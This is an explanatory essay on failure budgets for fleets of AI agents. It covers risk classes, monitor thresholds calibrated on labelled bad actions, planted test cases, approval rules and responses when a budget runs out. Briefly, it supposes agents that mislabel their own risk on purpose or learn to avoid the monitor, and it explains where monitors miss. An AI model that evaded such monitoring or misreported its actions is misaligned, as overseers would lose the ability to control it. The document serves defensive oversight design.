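Partnership on AI recommends that how closely people check an agent should depend on the stakes of its actions, how easily they can be reversed, and what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools. It rates access to sensitive personal data and changes to critical code as high-stakes, and scheduling and summarising as low-stakes. It counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.

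Stakes and reversibility are enough to sort individual actions into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Easily undone | Editing files under version control, drafting a reply | Staff time spent on repairs |
| Costly but recoverable | Refunding the wrong customer, breaking a database that has a tested backup | Budget of events |
| Irreversible and high-stakes | Exporting customer records, deleting the only copy of data | No allowance |

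Sorting actions by reversibility alone would put too many in the last class. About 8,000 of the fleet's actions each month are irreversible, but many are like emailing one customer. The company can apologise for a wrong email, so that action belongs in the middle class. Suppose only 100 of the 8,000 are also high-stakes. At 15 minutes each, a person could approve those 100 in 25 hours a month, whereas approving all 8,000 would take 2,000 hours.

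The class can also depend on where the agent is working. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run cloud systems, lets an agent make changes freely in a development environment but requires approval for changes in the live one. Deletions need approval in development and are forbidden in the live system.

The agent shouldn't classify its own actions by risk, because it could mislabel one by mistake or on purpose. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) instead applies fixed rules to each tool's specification to determine whether an action moves money, destroys data or commits the company to an outsider. Each risky class has a safe substitute. For example, the system logs a proposed deletion without carrying it out, and turns a large refund into a draft for a person to approve. The threshold for a large refund stays the same however much of the budget remains, so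 that a company can't relabel large refunds as small after a month with few failures.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the trade-off between categories so coarse that they block safe actions and categories so fine that they become a burden to maintain. A company could start with only three classes and split one when its failures turn out to differ greatly in how much damage they do.

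### How much can the people who bear the loss absorb?

For easily undone actions, the loss is mostly staff time. The example allows $5,000 a month, or about 83 hours at $60 an hour.

For recoverable actions, suppose the company repays its customers in full and can afford to lose $50,000 a month. If an average miss costs $10,000, the ceiling is five misses a month. The marginal rule for audits also gave five. If it had given fewer, the company should have used the lower figure, because the loss it can afford sets only an upper limit.

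Customers still have to cover a loss until the company repays them. A small firm might be able to cover $25,000 for a few weeks but not $250,000, so the example budget also caps the amount any one action can put at risk at $25,000.

The company has to decide whether $50,000 is an average or a limit for every month. If misses are independent and average five a month, about 38% of months will have more than five. For that to happen in only one month out of 20, the fleet would have to average 2.6 misses a month. The example treats $50,000 as an average and holds a reserve for bad months.

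Limiting each action doesn't limit the fleet's total exposure. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000. A price alert prompted all the agents to try to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the exposure averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times that amount.

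They then gave the fleet a shared account. Before each order, the system reserved 52% of the order's value, which the final loss should exceed only one time in 20, and rejected any order that would overdraw the account. All 300 runs stayed within the limit. All routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of orders in the rush did. A circuit breaker that stopped the fleet once observed losses reached the limit acted too late, and exposure reached 2.2 times the limit when loss reports were delayed.

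The shared account counts every order, good or bad, so it works even if the monitor misses everything. This makes it a useful addition to a failure budget when the amount at risk is known in advance, as with refunds. It's less clear how much to reserve for a customer's medical record. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also warn that real losses can exceed the limit if the reserved amounts don't account for a shared cause.

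### Bringing the misses down to the ceiling

Ten misses at $10,000 each cost $100,000 a month, which is twice the ceiling. The expected loss is

100 bad actions × 10% missed × $10,000,

so the company can meet the ceiling by halving any one of the three figures, or by cutting each of them by 21%.

Halving the damage is probably the best place to start. If tested backups reduce the average cost of a miss to $5,000, the company can afford all ten. Backups also help with misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, and an engineer can check that they work by restoring one. However, they can't recover money sent to the wrong person.

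To halve the number of bad actions, the company could tell its agents exactly what they may touch. This worked very well in the coding tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, although the instructions in those tests were unusually complete.

The company could halve the miss rate by lowering the monitor's threshold so that it also flags the next 10,000 most suspicious actions, which contain five of the ten misses in the earlier example. Reviewers would then see about 14,000 flags a month instead of 4,090, and the false alarm rate would rise from 0.4% to about 1.4%.

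*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that even small false alarm rates add up when the monitor has many chances to raise an alarm during one task. If false alarms are independent, a task with 50 actions has an 18% chance of at least one at the old rate and a 51% chance at the new one. The lower threshold is practical only if reviewers, or a stronger model, can clear false alarms quickly.

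### No allowance for irreversible actions

For irreversible, high-stakes actions, the company should remove the agent's permission or require approval beforehand. Removing the permission is much safer. Suppose the fleet takes 1,200 of these actions a year, one in 10,000 is bad, and the company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a bad one gets through. The monitor and the approver together must miss at most one in 120 bad actions. If the monitor misses 10%, the approver has to catch at least 11 of every 12 that the monitor misses. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had a much lower catch rate, six of 116.

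In Claude Code, an administrator can remove a permission with a deny rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, this rule blocks the action before it reaches the monitor, and nobody can override it. But a developer can cancel an organisation's softer rules by adding an exception.

Some agents need a dangerous permission to do their work. Whoever approves their requests should see few of them and have enough information to judge each one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design in which the approver sees the exact command, the reason for it and a preview of its effect. The approval covers only that command and expires. With 100 requests a month, the fleet's approver would see about five per working day. The company could plant some bad requests among them to check whether the approver is paying attention.

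### Setting the monitor's threshold

Suppose the company decides to halve the miss rate, from 10% to 5%. It needs to choose a threshold that will achieve this on actions it hasn't seen yet. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides a method for this that works whatever the distribution of the monitor's scores.

The company first collects n actions that it knows are bad, called calibration cases. It then tries different settings of the monitor, where a higher λ means a more cautious monitor. For each setting, it calculates R(λ), the share of the calibration cases that the monitor misses. It chooses the least cautious setting for which

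n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the ceiling on the expected miss rate, and B is the largest possible loss from one case. B is 1 if the monitor either catches a case or misses it. The second term allows for the next action by assuming the worst about it, namely that the monitor will miss it. If the monitor misses k of the n cases, the rule simplifies to

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Anthropic had 52 labelled cases of real overeager actions for auto mode. With a ceiling of 5%, the company can accept at most one miss, because one miss would give 2/53, or 3.8%, and two would give 3/53, or 5.7%. Even no misses would give 1/53, so the company can't guarantee a ceiling below about 1.9% with this many cases. A ceiling of 1% would need at least 99 cases. Auto mode's nine or so misses would support a ceiling of about 19%.

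The guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration cases. A company has just one set, which may be unrepresentative. With 52 cases and a threshold that misses one of them, there is about a 26% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this guarantee from a stricter one that holds with high probability. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the company would need at least 59 cases and no misses. For failures that cost $10,000 each, the stricter guarantee seems worth the extra cases.

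Both versions assume that future bad actions and the calibration cases are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and picked the calibration cases at random. Real fleets will often violate this assumption. Anthropic's 52 cases, for example, leave out bad actions that nobody noticed. New kinds of misbehaviour also appear. If a tenth of future bad actions are of a kind that the monitor always misses, and it misses 5% of the others, its overall miss rate is 14.5%.

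Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the calibration cases when the company knows how the mix of actions has changed. If it doesn't, the guarantee weakens as the new actions diverge from the old. The company should therefore recalibrate after every update to the agents or the monitor. Recalibrating on old cases won't help against an agent that has learned to avoid the monitor.

### What happened when researchers tried this

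Most work on language models has used these methods to limit false alarms, since harmless examples are easy to collect. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied one to a Claude model that screened emails for phishing. False alarms fell from 4% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails that the model missed rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. A company with a failure budget needs to limit misses first and then check whether it can tolerate the false alarms.

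Schirmer and colleagues kept a monitor's miss rate within a limit they set when it looked for errors in a model's solutions to maths problems, but strict limits caused many false alarms. They knew of no other monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a miss rate.

Thresholds can also fail on new data. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20%. Another test had only 23 independent harmless tasks for calibration, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold. That is the right response to too little data, though a company under pressure to launch might not accept it.

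*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets the user of a phone agent choose a harm budget. A model scores the risk of each tap or message, and the agent acts alone only when the score is below a calibrated threshold. With a budget of 5%, the harm rate on a set of dangerous tasks was 4.4%. However, AutoGLM, an agent tested for comparison, had a harm rate of 3.6% with no such control, so meeting a budget is not evidence that the control reduced harm. CORA did handle more of the tasks correctly, 80% compared with AutoGLM's 44%.

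Their budget would also be far too loose for the fleet, because it limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. A 1% limit would allow 10,000 bad actions a month, but the fleet attempts only 100, so the company could meet the limit with no monitor. A company that borrows the method should apply it to the bad actions alone, as in the formula with 52 cases.

### Audits, the reserve and the owner

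The company in this example relies mainly on planted bad actions to check that the fleet is within its ceiling. Random audits can't confirm this, because it would take about 600,000 clean ones to show that the monitor misses no more than five bad actions a month. If the company plants 1,000 bad actions a month and the monitor misses 50, its miss rate on them is 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. If the monitor also catches 95 real bad actions, that rate implies that it misses about five. The company also audits a random 1% of unflagged actions, mostly to look for kinds of failure that the planted cases leave out.

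At $2 each, the flags cost about $28,000 a month to review, the random audits $20,000 and the planted cases $2,000. The $50,000 total roughly equals the losses the budget allows.

The reserve starts with the expected loss of $600,000 a year. The company adds $230,000 in case the monitor fails for a week, during which about 23 bad actions would get through. The added amount is a guess based on one bad scenario and doesn't cover a fault that makes every agent misbehave at once.

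Somebody has to be responsible for the budget, and it should not be the executive whose results depend on how much work the agents do. Thurgood's example policy for software outages names the person who approved it, sets a review date about a year later, and sends disputes about the calculation to the chief technology officer. Agents change faster, so the fleet's budget is reviewed every six months and after each update.

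### When the budget runs out

Google's software teams stop releasing changes when they run out of error budget. This makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Thurgood. Stopping changes would help less with a fleet of agents, whose ordinary actions cause failures even when nothing has changed. A company whose agents run out of budget should stop model updates and new permissions, but it also has to reduce what the agents can do alone. *Beyond Code Generation* similarly describes autonomy as a "budgeted privilege".

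Stopping causes its own problems. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and some of the later releases will almost inevitably break. Work for agents would pile up too, and people might then rush through it. It is better to respond in stages. In a scenario from Google Cloud, engineers first get an automatic alert, then ask the developers for help, and block releases only if the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause.

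Google also adjusts its agents' freedom continuously. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a risk assessment before each action that considers how much error budget remains, whether an incident is under way and the time of day. For example, taking a group of servers out of service may be safe on a quiet night but risky at a busy hour. Google can do this because it can measure outages directly. The company running the fleet can only estimate its misses, so its rules should allow for the estimate being off by chance.

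In the example, the company restricts the agents if the monitor misses more than 61 of a month's 1,000 planted cases, or if more than nine real misses are discovered within any 30 days. When the fleet is at its ceiling, chance alone would trigger the first rule about one month in 20 and the second about once a year, even if every miss were discovered. The 30-day window rolls forward each day, as Google Cloud recommends, so the response doesn't depend on whether a failure happens early or late in the month.

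Claude Code's auto mode has a much faster rule. Anthropic returns a session to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, a session would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect twenty blocks from false alarms alone, so triggering the rule usually means that something is wrong. But the rule counts only blocked actions, so a session in which the monitor misses everything never triggers it. The rule also hands the session to a person, and in Anthropic's experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, though a user who has just seen three blocks may be more alert than those testers were. A company could use a similar rule to stop a single agent quickly, alongside a monthly budget for failures that the monitor misses.

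People will ask for exceptions. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, an approved exception goes into a separate account and doesn't raise the ordinary limit, so a reviewer can see how much extra risk the managers have accepted.

### The illustrative budget

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every action by the fleet, over a rolling 30 days |
| Easily undone actions | Up to $5,000 of staff time for repairs |
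| Costly but recoverable actions | An average of five undetected bad actions and $50,000 of losses; no action may risk more than $25,000 |
| Irreversible, high-stakes actions | No allowance; agents can't delete data without a backup or change the monitor, and exports of customer records need approval |
| Monitor | At most a 5% miss rate, recalibrated after each update |
| Monthly checks | All flags, a random 1% of unflagged actions and 1,000 planted cases |
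| Reserve | $830,000 a year |
| Owner | A named executive with no stake in the agents' output |
| Review | Every six months and after each update |
| One miss found | Repair the damage, tell whoever lost by it and fix the cause |
| More than 61 planted misses in a month, or more than nine known real ones in any 30 days | Freeze updates and new permissions; agents may only propose recoverable actions until the owner signs off on a fix |
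| Three known misses at one customer | The same restrictions, for that customer's agents |

### How the budget could backfire

People may treat the ceiling as a target. A manager whose agents have missed two bad actions this month might relax the checks because the budget allows three more. The company can reduce this temptation by not letting teams carry over or draw on unused allowance, and by requiring the owner to approve any looser threshold. It can also apply ALARP, which requires teams to keep making reasonably practicable improvements below the ceiling.

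A team could also meet the ceiling by planting easy cases, so another group should write the planted cases and add a version of every real miss discovered. This only partly solves the problem, because nobody can check whether the planted cases resemble the undiscovered misses.

A budget can also discourage detection. If the company counted only known misses against the budget, each discovery would bring the team closer to losing its agents' autonomy, and the easiest way to stay within the budget would be to stop looking for misses. British aid had a similar problem, because organisations often had to cover the losses they reported.

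The main remedy is to count the estimated number of misses against the budget. If the estimate is five and an auditor finds one of them, the count is still five, but the company can now repair the damage. The rule about nine known misses brings back some of the bad incentive, but it seems worth keeping because without it the company might do nothing about a run of real harm that its planted tests failed to predict. Complaints also help, since the team doesn't control them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google system that groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media, and finds outages that ordinary monitoring misses.

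Averages can hide one bad site, as GiveDirectly's did in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Angelopoulos and colleagues' remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group and use the most cautious one, but this needs far more data than the fleet has. For a 5% ceiling, the company would need at least 19 labelled bad actions from every customer. With 100 customers of equal size, each customer's agents produce about one bad action a month, so the model would change long before the company had 19 from each.

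The example uses a cruder rule and restricts a customer's agents after three known misses in 30 days. If misses were spread evenly and independently among the 100 customers, one of them would reach that limit by chance only about once in 14 years, so reaching it would be strong evidence of a local problem. The rule can't help a customer who never notices the damage, but contacting a random sample of customers would find some of those cases.

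The hardest problem is that some losses fall on people who had no say. Customers can read the ceilings in their contract, ask for stricter ones or go elsewhere, but the people named in a customer's records can't, and many won't know that an agent has access to their data. The company can count their losses in full when it sets the ceiling, and can limit how many records an agent may open, which protects them somewhat but still leaves the decision to the company. There is no known way for a company to get the consent of everyone its agents might harm, so a regulator or a court has to set the limit for these people.
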